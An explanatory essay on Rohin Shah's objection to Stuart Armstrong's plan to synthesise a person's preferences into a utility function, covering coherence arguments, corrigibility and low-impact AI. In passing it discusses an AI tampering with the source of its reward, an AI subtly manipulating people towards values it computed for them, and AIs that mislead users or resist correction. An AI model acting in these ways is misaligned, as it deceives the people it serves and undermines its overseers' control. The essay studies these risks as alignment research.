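# Rohin Shah's objection to Stuart Armstrong's plan for turning human preferences into a utility function

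## What did Armstrong propose to build?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. An old idea is to express what people want in a form that a machine can maximise. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for doing this one person at a time. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of work in the field, answered that such a construction is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and that other approaches looked more tractable.

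Armstrong proposed to build a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with such a rule and some idea of what its actions may lead to can choose the action that scores highest on average. This appeals to AI designers because a utility function also scores situations that nobody foresaw, which a list of instructions would not cover. Armstrong also expected utility functions to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. The term has several uses, and *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* warns that people cause problems when they assume one without saying so. Armstrong means a summary of what a particular person cares about. He does not think such a summary already exists in anyone's head, and wants to synthesise it from the person's many partial and conflicting preferences. He calls the result U_H, the utility function of human H at about one moment.

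### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong's agenda belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation, and the person is supposedly trying to maximise that score. Inferring it requires some idea of how good the person is at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much the inferred reward function depends on this.

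They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents the person's goals. The planner p turns those goals into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Behaviour, written π, is the planner applied to the reward, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both R and p from it.

Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where a bishop can take it. Most onlookers would say that she wanted to win and missed the bishop. But her behaviour fits these readings just as well:

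- She is perfectly rational and has reward R, which gives 1 point for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She wanted to lose the queen.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and has reward −R. Every move she makes is the one she likes least, and she reliably picks it.
- She has no goals at all. Her reward is zero everywhere, and she follows fixed rules of the form "in this position, make this move".

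Watching her for longer does not help. The paper assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all these readings still predict her behavior perfectly. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that makes it fit her behavior. An AI that picks a reward function and acts on it therefore takes a large risk. Whatever it does, its regret (the value it fails to deliver) is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that the evidence has not ruled out.

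Scientists often break such ties with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any reading that fits the chess player contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, because applying its planner to its reward generates that behaviour. So no reading can be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. A few lines of code turn that description into any of the three odd readings, so they are barely longer than it and close to the shortest possible.

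The sensible reading must also specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. The paper's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for something, and shifts it more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length that these details make the sensible reading more complex, but they leave this as a conjecture. They do prove a more disturbing result, given a reasonable choice of programming language. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the sensible reading leaves the behaviour the same and hardly changes the complexity, so a test of simplicity cannot distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose.

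In physics, two theories that will always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, as Armstrong remarks in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. But a helper who must act on someone's preferences needs to know which theory of them is right, even when both predict the same behavior, because "wants to win" and "wants to lose" call for opposite kinds of help.

The way out is what the paper calls a normative assumption, a choice about what counts as a preference, which observing behaviour cannot settle. People make such assumptions constantly, which is why the onlookers agree about the queen. The agenda assumes that preferences are found in mental models. If the player pictured the game ahead and labelled victory as good, then she wanted to win, whatever move she made. Two agents can behave identically and have different mental models, so a theorem about behaviour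 alone no longer applies. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing forces anyone to make this choice, and that it conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that only a mind's functional role matters. The method also depends on finding those models inside a brain, which is much harder than observing behaviour.

### From mental models to one function

Armstrong proposed to build the utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's own mental model that differ in only one respect. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone who would like company at the cinema. That person's model contains only the film, the person and the friend who may or may not come. Each partial preference also has a weight,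 based on how strongly the person holds it.

Before an AI can use such a model, it must know what the parts refer to. This is the symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong would use prediction to solve it. If somebody proposes that a certain pattern of neural firing stands for hunger, the test is whether the pattern predicts eating. If it predicts sex instead, the proposal was wrong and "sex" is the better label. Concepts also come with what he calls a web of connotations, the other things that normally go along with them, and in everyday life it matters little which of these the AI tracks. The definitions of internal variables also need limits, because with enough freedom one can always contrive a variable that happens to track something in the outside world.

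A person has only a model or two in mind at any moment, which is too few for the procedure to work from, so it needs the person's answers to hypothetical questions. Asking questions can create new preferences, however. Armstrong therefore relies on one-step hypotheticals, which take the person only a short way from their present state of mind and need no long build-up that might sway them. The hypotheticals may be outlandish (what if plants were conscious?), but he gives the answers to those less weight because a concept's usual connotations may no longer hold together. For example, it is unclear whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense people care about.

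Next the AI extends these narrow comparisons to all situations. For example, a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. Armstrong proposes using machine learning to group similar preferences and fit a general rule to each group. He first wrote that standard techniques should already be able to do this. A reader asked how they could extend a wish for happy conscious experiences to arbitrary physical systems, when nobody knows how to determine which of those systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet and attributed the difficulty to the problem of symbol grounding.

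The extended preferences now cover the same outcomes, but on different scales, because utility has no natural unit. They have to be normalised before they are added together, since doubling every score in one preference would double its weight in the sum. Armstrong long favoured the mean-max rule, which sets the average score to 0 and the best to 1, and he applied it to partial preferences in *Toy model piece #2*. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* he prefers, as an ideal, to copy the rate at which people trade one preference against another.

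The procedure then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions, because human preferences are rarely exact opposites. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. Identity preferences, which concern the kind of person one wants to be, are an exception. Because he thinks these are more fragile, he combines them by default with a softened minimum instead of a sum, so that no single one loses too much.

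People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what their preferences should be or how they should be combined. These change the weights. For example, a wish to be thin and a wish for a slice of cake both enter the sum, but the wish to be thin gains weight if the person would rather their long-term wishes prevailed. Each meta-preference can affect only preferences at lower levels, which prevents circularity. A higher-level preference need not prevail, so a vague desire to live by some formal standard should not override a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences, such as a philosopher's wish that simple principles count for more, are about the synthesis itself and change how preferences are combined. Armstrong specifies a default for every step so that the procedure always reaches an answer, even for someone who has never thought about these questions.

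The preferences used as inputs provide some protection against a monstrous result. If a person strongly wants humanity not to die, that preference is included in the sum and lowers the value of any outcome in which everyone is dead. The designers can also check the finished function against a few general criteria of their own. Armstrong adds that if a small change to the synthesis would lead to disaster, something has gone wrong with the whole approach.

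### A worked example

Suppose someone is choosing between three jobs and has two preferences, A for interesting work and B for free evenings. The jobs' scores on A average 5 and the highest is 10, so mean-max normalisation subtracts 5 from each score and divides the result by 5. Their scores on B average 3 and the highest is 6, so it subtracts 3 and divides by 3.

| Job | A | B | A, normalised | B, normalised | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with B's weight halved |
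|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Library | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Office | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the library wins with a score of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.28. If a meta-preference, "I want to care less about leisure", then halves B's weight to 0.2, the laboratory wins.

The choice of scale affects the result as much as the meta-preference did. Adding the raw scores with the original weights puts the laboratory ahead of the library by 6 to 4.8. Setting each preference's worst score to 0 and its best to 1 makes the two jobs tie at 0.6. Even the mean-max result depends on how the options are listed. If the laboratory has two identical vacancies and the list includes both, the averages shift and the laboratory wins by 0.36 to 0.04. Armstrong raised a related doubt in *Best utility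 normalisation method to date?* Mean-max compares the best an agent could do with what a random policy would achieve, and "random policy" is not well defined.

How worrying this is depends on what the synthesis is for. Armstrong asks for a function that is adequate and avoids disaster, rather than the one true ranking of good options, and all of these rules rank the office job last. But a table with three jobs cannot show that the rules would still agree on the worst options when the inputs are millions of hypothetical preferences about every possible future.

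Later in 2019 Armstrong gave up the normalise-and-add step himself. *Toy model piece #5* describes a case in which that step ranks two options as equal although the only direct comparison between them favours one. He replaced it with a method that picks the utility function with the smallest total penalty. Each preference of weight w for outcome H over outcome G adds w × (w − (U(H) − U(G)))² to the penalty for a candidate function U. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each with weight 1, the three gaps in utility cannot all equal 1. The function with the smallest penalty has a gap of 2/3 between X and Y, 2/3 between Y and Z, and 4/3 between X and Z.

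In October 2019 Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applied this method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The partial preferences had weights, such as 20 for "the right bin over the wrong bin" and 12 for "the right bin over the floor". The method combined them into a score of 10.46 points for each correctly placed cube and 8.60 for each egg, and a meta-preference then removed some strange values for objects left on the conveyor belt. The exercise tested only the later steps of the method, because Armstrong wrote the partial preferences by hand and assumed that their symbols were already grounded. It also led him to think that there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

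### Armstrong's odds and the limits he saw

Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that his approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other alignment methods. He believed several of those methods need a simplified U_H anyway. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large conceptual hole, though he warned that the founders of AI, who met at Dartmouth in 1956 with plans for a summer's work, could have claimed the same.

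Armstrong lists several limits of his agenda. U_H corrects a person's mistakes about facts but keeps their values, so a bigot's U_H is bigoted. The agenda also does not settle how to combine different people's utility functions. A more fundamental limit is that people tend to reject values imposed on them. If an AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer", the person will almost inevitably say "no", and that refusal is itself a preference that no computed answer can satisfy. Armstrong suggests that people might accept the result more readily if they helped to construct it. He also wonders whether an AI with a safe enough U_H should subtly manipulate people towards it. A reader pointed out that people who discovered the manipulation would have more reason to rebel.

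Moral growth poses a related problem, because many people regard it as part of who they are, but U_H records their values at one moment. New facts can still change what they favour. For example, someone who wants whichever political system makes humanity flourish may learn that it is anarchism. But a change in the values themselves counts as a loss by the standard of the old values, so an efficient maximiser will tend to prevent it. Armstrong considered a built-in slider that makes people less selfish over time, but thought it felt like a cheat, since everyone would know the end point in advance. He left the problem open.

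Armstrong thinks the hardest problem is that human values are underdefined. He told the Future of Life Institute that he could deal fairly easily with values being contradictory, changeable and open to manipulation, but not with their failure to cover situations nobody has considered. He asks what people should think of a subspecies bred to want slavery strongly, though not to enjoy it. Ordinary intuitions about slavery conflict in this case because they assume coercion, and there is none. In 2019 he proposed avoiding futures in which moral categories break down, because large losses seem likelier there than large gains. By the time of another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he had been working for some time on how an AI might sensibly extend a concept to cases unlike those it learned from, such as whether a novel arrangement of sausage and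 bread is a hot dog.

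## What exactly did Shah object to?

Shah replied to this agenda in two short paragraphs in issue 60 of the Alignment Newsletter, published in July 2019. He summarised Armstrong's agenda in one entry and gave his opinion in the next, which covered a critique of the agenda by Charlie Steiner.

Shah agreed with both of Steiner's criticisms. The first was that the agenda relies on hand-designed parts, while machine learning tends to favour general methods and more computation. The second was that nobody knows how to make an AI's concepts match a person's. Shah added that he is generally sceptical of approaches that impose a particular structure on the synthesis. He also wrote that finding a utility function or "goal" that the AI can safely optimise is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for alignment. He expected finding one to be very difficult, so he preferred to look into approaches that seemed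 more tractable.

Shah called the project very difficult, not impossible, and he did not name a better alternative. He thought the problems behind the agenda were important and was happy to see them all in one post. He also liked that Armstrong was aiming directly at a full solution.

As evidence of the difficulty, Shah cited an early commentator's remark, quoted in Armstrong's agenda, about having to "solve at least 5 major open problems in philosophy" rigorously enough to write the solutions as code. Armstrong agreed that the project was extremely ambitious, but replied that any successful alignment project will have to solve the same problems eventually, if only implicitly. Both think the work is hard, but they disagree about whether it is necessary.

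### Coherence without a goal

Shah did not explain "not necessary" in the newsletter, but an essay he had already written for a 2018-2019 sequence on value learning supplies an argument for it. He connected that argument to Armstrong's work himself, in a 2019 discussion under another of Armstrong's posts. There he described, but did not accept, the view that a powerful AI must look like an expected utility maximiser and that people therefore need to work out the right utility function.

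The view Shah rejected starts from coherence arguments, according to which an agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility will accept needless losses. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. After three trades, it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out circles like this, the agent always maximises the average value of some utility function.

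A superintelligent AI should have no lapses of this kind that people can spot, because it would spot them first. It will therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people in AI safety also believe that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Together, these claims make it seem that we have to find the right function.

Shah accepts that the AI will look like a maximiser, but he denies that this tells us anything about how it will behave. Take any agent and write down its policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history. Then define a utility function U over histories h and actions a:

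U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score more. So it maximises U, whatever it does.

For example, a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator only twitches, but it perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes. One reader objected that a robot maximising its twitches might seize resources to keep itself from breaking down. Shah replied that this robot is not trying to maximise anything. He had derived the function from the robot's behaviour, so if the motor fails on Tuesday, the function gives 1 to that failure.

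The formula needs a fix if the agent's run can end. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch every second, and the third twitch burns out the motor. It scores 3. If it had rested in the third second and then twitched ten more times, it would have scored 12, so it was not maximising U. A reader who had co-written a paper with the same construction suggested scoring the agent 0 forever once it departs from its policy. The robot then scores 2 for resting, less than the 3 it gets for twitching. Shah had been assuming runs that never end, where the problem does not arise.

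The construction works because the "outcomes" are whole histories of the world. An apple at noon, after two trades, is a different outcome from an apple at nine, so no later choice can contradict an earlier one. Even the agent with the fruit might prefer histories that contain circular trades. The theorem constrains behavior more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but it gives no reason to think that an AI's preferences must be about snapshots. Human preferences often aren't about snapshots either. People have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead, so Armstrong lets U_H depend on history.

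Shah concludes that coherence does not make an AI goal-directed, a term he leaves partly to intuition. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he counts an agent as goal-directed if it searches through actions for the one that best achieves some measure of goodness, though he makes exceptions, such as an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A". Grace (2021), who sets out Shah's argument in order to dispute it, explains that the term's meaning matters because not all behaviour is dangerous to humanity. If a notion of goal-directedness fits every possible behaviour, we cannot infer that an AI is dangerous from the fact that it is goal-directed in that sense.

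Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from the theorem. A later critic thought he had missed the point, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, usually bases the reward on later results and so weeds out agents that waste energy going in circles. Another reader replied that this supplies the premise Shah said was missing. The argument that AI is dangerous needs some reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes, and training it on results is a good one. Developers already do this when they reward models for answers that a computer can check.

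*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A table listing an arbitrary action for every possible history would be larger than the physical universe, so any AI that people can build must follow a more compact rule, such as pursuing a goal. Shah answered that twitching at random is also a compact rule, though he largely accepted the broader point.

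Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proved that for most randomly drawn reward functions, the best policy steers towards situations that keep more options open. Reward functions that make twitching optimal exist, but they are unusual. Turner acknowledged that people do not choose reward functions at random, but he doubted that this matters much.

When Shah wrote the sequence, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning would lead to general AI. He later came to think it had more of a chance, and so that powerful AI systems were more likely to be goal-directed. His logical point stands, but it is less comforting if the AI that people build will have goals anyway, because somebody then has to make sure those goals are good. The goals still need not be a finished summary of a person's values, since "help this person" is also a goal.

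### Armstrong's case for a utility function

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because other kinds of preferences drift. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described someone who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie. That person might swap back to the mousse, but would then notice they had gone in a circle and stop. The dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers.

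Armstrong expects the same pressure to affect people's deeper values once they can change their own minds more easily. He thinks some investment bankers have already made themselves into expected-money maximisers, at least within a range. He argues that if people are going to be pushed towards utility functions anyway, it is better to build a good one now than to end up with one by accident.

This is a better argument than the bare theorem, but it assumes the agent has something to lose. *There are no coherence theorems*, which disputes the usual coherence arguments, defines this loss in terms of dominated strategies. One strategy is dominated by another if it is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The twitching robot cares about nothing, so it cannot lose in this sense. The person with the desserts avoids further losses just by remembering the earlier trades,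 without first acquiring a utility function.

Where an agent does have preferences, pressure towards coherence may well have the effect that Armstrong expects. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It could buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls. AI Impacts thinks that such a creature is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to develop a taste for some odd sequence of trades, so its preferences would probably stay close to what they were but conflict less.

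That supports Armstrong's view of what happens to creatures with preferences, including people. But nothing in the original preferences favoured twelve over eleven or fourteen. A designer who fixes the price in advance prevents drift by making a choice that the creature had not made. Armstrong accepts this, which is why he talks about synthesising preferences rather than discovering them. The risk of drift is a good reason to want U_H if someone must settle a person's values for good, but it does not show that an AI needs those values settled before it can be safe.

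Armstrong also argues that insisting on a utility function rules out almost nothing. A utility function could include even a person's wish for their preferences to depend on the order in which they meet things. It could also represent the preferences of someone who lives by rules, by assigning 1 to obeying all of them and 0 to breaking any. He admits that this function would act almost exactly like a constraint on behaviour and might lack the properties people usually expect of utility functions.

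Here he comes close to conceding Shah's point. The rule-follower's function is Shah's construction with a rulebook in place of a policy. If an AI that merely obeys rules counts as having a utility function, then an AI can have one without anybody synthesising human preferences. This function also lacks the guidance in unforeseen situations that made utility functions attractive to designers. If seven of ten plans are certain to obey every rule, all seven score 1, and the function does not rank any of them above the others.

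It also matters whether a utility function only describes an AI's behaviour or the AI calculates and maximises it. Suppose one plan would cure a disease but has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, while doing nothing has a 0.9% chance. The rule-follower's function gives the plan an expected score of 0.99 and doing nothing 0.991, so an AI that maximises this function will do nothing. It will also have a reason to take extreme measures to reduce the remaining 0.9%. An AI that checks whether each plan is acceptably safe, and then does what it was asked, has no such reason, even though we can write down a utility function that describes its behaviour after the fact.

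In his essay, Shah distinguishes between describing an AI's behaviour with a utility function and building an AI to maximise one explicitly. He expects an AI of the second kind to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Armstrong's agenda is meant to produce a function for an AI to maximise explicitly. Armstrong's argument that utility functions can capture anything applies only to descriptions, so it doesn't show that an AI should be built this way.

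Armstrong also has a more practical argument. In his experience, the alternatives to a utility function are ad hoc, incomplete or poorly defined. He once devised one himself, for an agent whose preferences depend on the order of its choices, but he would never seriously suggest building it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants an AI with no utility function. Shah's twitching robot does not answer it, because the robot shows only that a harmless alternative is logically possible, and designing a useful one is much harder.

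### Why a good function might not be enough

Shah gave no reason in the newsletter for "not sufficient" either, and his other writing offers only hints. He was talking about a function that the AI "can safely optimize", so he was not worried, at this point, that the function itself would be wrong. He most likely meant that somebody would still have to build an AI that actually pursues it.

Armstrong's toy robot, which sorts red cubes and blue eggs, can illustrate the problem. Suppose its designers use the finished utility function as the reward in training, and every cube the robot sees is red. The robot might learn to put red things in the cube bin. It would score perfectly in training, then put the first red egg in the wrong bin. The utility function would score that egg correctly, but the robot would have learned a different aim.

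In his 2019 exchange with Armstrong, Shah similarly suggested that a superintelligent AI might know what people would want it to do and still not optimise for it. He also described a different route to safety, which would need a theory of optimisation and a way of directing an AI's efforts towards helping a person. This suggests that he saw directing the AI as a separate problem, which a definition of human preferences would not solve.

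His essay on coherence contains another possible reason. An AI that maximises its total reward by any means may take control of whatever issues the reward. If a computer calculates U_H and sends the AI a score, tampering with the computer could earn a higher score than serving the person. Shah mentions a remedy from Daniel Dewey, having the AI judge any change to its standards by the standards it had before the change. But he admits he does not know how to build AI systems that reliably avoid such problems.

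Readers of the agenda found another gap in Armstrong's method. It works out what the symbols in a person's head refer to, but U_H must also connect to the AI's own model of the world. One reader asked how to tell an AI to optimise for what the ideal synthesis would produce. Armstrong suggested giving the AI a grounding for the symbols, a definition of what people want and some valid ways of approximating it, but said this needed more research.

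Armstrong would probably not dispute that U_H is insufficient by itself. He told the Future of Life Institute that technical work on keeping an AI's goals stable should be necessary for any approach, including his own. Almost any single piece of alignment research is insufficient by itself, so this is a weak objection on its own. It is stronger when combined with Shah's point about difficulty, because someone who solved all five philosophical problems would still have to get an AI to act on the answer.

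## Does safe AI first need a definition of human preferences?

In June 2019, eight days after he published the agenda, Armstrong defended it by working backwards from success. Suppose somebody has built an AI that is aligned with human preferences. He saw four natural ways in which this could have happened:

1. A proxy worked. The AI learned from something that stands in for preferences, such as people's choices, and nobody had to say what a preference really is.
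2. The AI was corrigible, meaning that it helped its overseers to correct, redirect or shut it down, and they steered it to a tolerable result.
3. Something new worked, for reasons nobody has thought of yet.
4. Somebody found a grounded definition of human preferences, and the AI acted on it.

The agenda takes the fourth route, which requires a definition of preference, a way to combine and extend preferences, and a way to include meta-preferences without getting stuck in a loop. Armstrong allowed that other methods could meet these requirements, but he had come to see the overall structure as inevitable.

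Defining human preferences is inevitable only for someone who takes the fourth route. To show that everyone must do it, Armstrong must also show that the other routes fail or lead back to the fourth. One reader argued that the first two lead back. Designers who rely on a proxy can't tell how closely it matches people's preferences without knowing those preferences. Designers who want an AI to have little impact must say which impacts people care about. Both points are sound, but neither obviously calls for a complete definition. A shop, for example, can find out that its sales figures are a poor guide to what customers like by asking a few of them.

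Armstrong put the claim more cautiously in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He set aside success through a single trick or through tool-like AI, and said that any other route to real alignment would require solving almost all the problems on his list, "directly or indirectly". He admitted that his claim relied heavily on this phrase, though he felt that people would have to do quite a bit of the work directly. Shah can accept that the problems must be solved at least indirectly, because an AI could solve them by working out what people want after they have switched it on, without anyone having to solve them first.

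### Leaving the problem to the AI

Shah made roughly this argument in the comments on Armstrong's post. He was replying to Gordon Worley, who was also working on a theory of human preferences and complained that AI safety researchers dismissed the fourth route. Shah said they might dismiss it because a superintelligent AI will be able to figure out our preferences, so people only need to make sure it has an incentive to figure them out and satisfy them. Shah himself wouldn't dismiss work on a definition, but because of this argument it wasn't his highest priority.

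Worley thought that this only deferred the problem. Somebody has to keep the AI aligned long enough to finish the job, and judge whether it would do so in a way people would accept. That judgement needs an adequate theory of what values are. Worley compared the current understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics 120 years earlier, which worked for most purposes but broke down when people pushed them to their limits.

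Shah replied that Worley was describing a theory of preferences, not the grounded definition in Armstrong's fourth route. A theory explains what preferences are and what would count as getting them right. A grounded definition, as Shah understood it, also requires somebody to compute a representation of people's preferences. Someone could have the theory without that representation, just as an engineer can know what makes a thermometer accurate without knowing the temperature everywhere. Shah was mostly arguing against the need for the representation. He was unsure whether safety requires the theory, but agreed that it would help people judge whether an AI was aligned.

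Shah could also imagine doing without the theory, if people learned how to direct an AI's efforts towards helping a person. Worley objected that nobody can say what this means without saying what the person wants. Shah thought the unexplained parts were "optimization", "try" and "help", and did not find it obvious that "help" depends on "want". Worley seems right that it does, but helping someone requires knowing only some of what they want. For example, a locksmith can help a person who is locked out without knowing what they want for the distant future.

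Shah's best point in this exchange was that even if every good future requires people to work out their preferences, that does not explain why they must do so before they build superintelligent AI. Worley replied that nobody has a decisive argument that people can manage without a theory of preferences, and that he would rather have a theory and not need it. Shah agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of other unsolved problems, such as detecting when a system is optimising for something. By the end they agreed that some people should work on a theory, and differed only over whether safe AI is impossible without one.

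Armstrong joined in to say that he was aiming to have an AI figure out people's preferences. His theorem shows that this is hard, because "what humans want" is not a defined fact that an AI could discover without extra assumptions. Shah thought the theorem was a problem for someone building an explicit system for learning preferences, but not for a generally capable AI that learns them along with everything else.

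### Learning enough for the task

In his sequence on value learning, Shah distinguished between ambitious and narrow value learning. The aim of ambitious value learning, and of Armstrong's agenda, is to find a utility function that a superintelligent AI could safely maximise. The aim of narrow value learning is to learn only what a person wants in a particular task or setting.

Shah knew the theorem well when he drew this distinction, and he included Armstrong's post about it in the sequence. The theorem applies to narrow tasks too, but mistakes there are usually easier to correct. An AI that books someone's travel can begin with ordinary assumptions about travellers and ask her when it is unsure. If it still makes a bad booking, she can cancel it, and the mistake costs her the price of a ticket. If an AI relies on a wrong assumption to decide the future of humanity, nobody may be able to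 reverse the decision.

Shah sketched a future built on this more modest kind of AI. The systems would have common sense about how to behave in human society. They would speed up technology and help people make better decisions, while people stayed in charge of the overall direction. If people later wanted an AI to colonise space and arrange it according to their values without supervision, they could first spend a long time reflecting on those values, then solve alignment for that kind of AI and build it. They would still have to solve Armstrong's problem, but they could leave it until last, when they would have better tools for solving it.

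The plan depends on nobody building the unsupervised AI too early. It also assumes that narrow systems will be useful enough to compete, and there is now some evidence for this. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues described AssistanceZero, a method for training an assistant that isn't told its user's goal. They tested it in Minecraft, where the assistant helps a user build a structure while inferring which of more than 10^400 possible structures the user wants. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by planning ahead. A neural network predicts what the user will do and which results will earn reward, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

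This supports Shah, since the assistant was useful without a general definition of what its users valued. But the researchers decided what could count as a goal, and they modelled how people build. Those are the kind of assumptions that Armstrong's theorem shows are needed. They were easy to make because everyone knew the user was trying to build something, and a misplaced block does no harm.

Some critics would drop preferences as the target of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which cites Shah among those who had questioned the usual focus on preferences, favours norms suited to an AI's social role. A tutor, for example, should not write a pupil's essay just because the pupil would prefer it. Using such norms would make U_H unnecessary for many kinds of AI, but people would still have to choose the norms and decide what to do in cases they don't cover.

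### Can an AI be corrigible without knowing human values?

Narrow systems may not be enough if people want a very capable AI that works on many things at once. For that case, Shah looked to corrigibility, following Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano describes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants at that moment. Christiano argues that an AI does not need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want its off button to work and don't want it to lie to them.

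He contrasts this with an AI that has its own version of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only when that serves them. If its version is slightly wrong, the AI and the overseer become adversaries. This could happen with an AI maximising a slightly mistaken U_H, unless U_H gave enough weight to accepting correction. A corrigible AI that is slightly mistaken still knows that its overseer would like the mistake fixed, so Christiano expects small errors to shrink over time. He says that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designers have to get close enough to corrigibility but do not have to get human values exactly right. He grants that an AI which learned to be corrigible in training might still fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

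Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubts that this avoids the problem of human values. He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. A valet who puts the best pictures of one nephew on top is manipulating him, and a representative selection would be better. But the billionaire may be going senile and want to choose as he would have done in his prime, while also being mistaken about what he was like then. In that case, it is not clear which version of him the valet should keep in control. Or he may want to give the money to charity but have only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Whatever the valet teaches him will then shape what he comes to value.

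Armstrong concludes that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires the AI to figure out human values, and that it adds little once the AI has done so. He thinks moderate versions could still be useful along the way.

Shah replied that Armstrong was judging corrigibility by its results, when it also depends on the AI's motives. Suppose the AI steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs. This is corrigible if the AI has noticed that he is frugal and thinks he would care about those costs, but not if it does so because such charities are easier for it to evaluate. Ideally it would list the ways it could persuade him and ask which he would endorse. Shah admitted that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motives, but he thought the problem looked tractable.

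As a test, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object and a corrigible AI will change course. An AI that hides its aim will have to keep its story consistent under further questions, and Christiano thought such elaborate deception would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that true statements can also mislead people. For example, a manipulative valet could say it was helping the billionaire write his will, as its programming specified.

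Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, raised a harder case, in which an AI honestly offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. The user asks questions, gets honest answers and ends up convinced of something wrong. Shah's appeal to motives does not help, because the AI's motives are good. The AI also defers to what the user thinks now, so it has no reason to steer the user back to the earlier view. Christiano agreed that this was an open problem, but he regarded it as separate from corrigibility and less urgent, since people who deliberate without an AI can also reach the wrong moral conclusion.

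Dai's case is a good reason to keep working on how people's values should change, even if AI systems are corrigible. It is a weaker reason to settle those values in advance, because although U_H would stop a person from drifting into a moral mistake, it would also preserve any mistakes in their original values.

### How much of human preference does safety need?

Armstrong's fullest reply to people who hope to make AI safe without first defining human preferences is *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019). He imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI, which is meant to do its job while changing little else. It has four possible outputs, three of which turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the scientists can never remember which.

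Armstrong points out that you have to know what matters to people to see that an AI that might start a nuclear war is not low-impact. He invents a utility function that gives 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during a certain hour and takes away 10^(10^10) points if one does. Measured by that function, the yellow light coming on would have a far larger impact than a nuclear war.

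Armstrong agrees that this is a silly utility function. But he argues that the designers have to rule it out, and that they need some knowledge of human values to do so. They cannot just tell the AI to avoid irreversible changes, because every action has irreversible physical effects. Walking across a room, for example, permanently alters the air currents. A low-impact AI needs the information that people care about the vases in the room and not about the air. Armstrong thinks corrigibility has the same problem, because designers cannot separate safe behaviour from dangerous behaviour in purely abstract terms.

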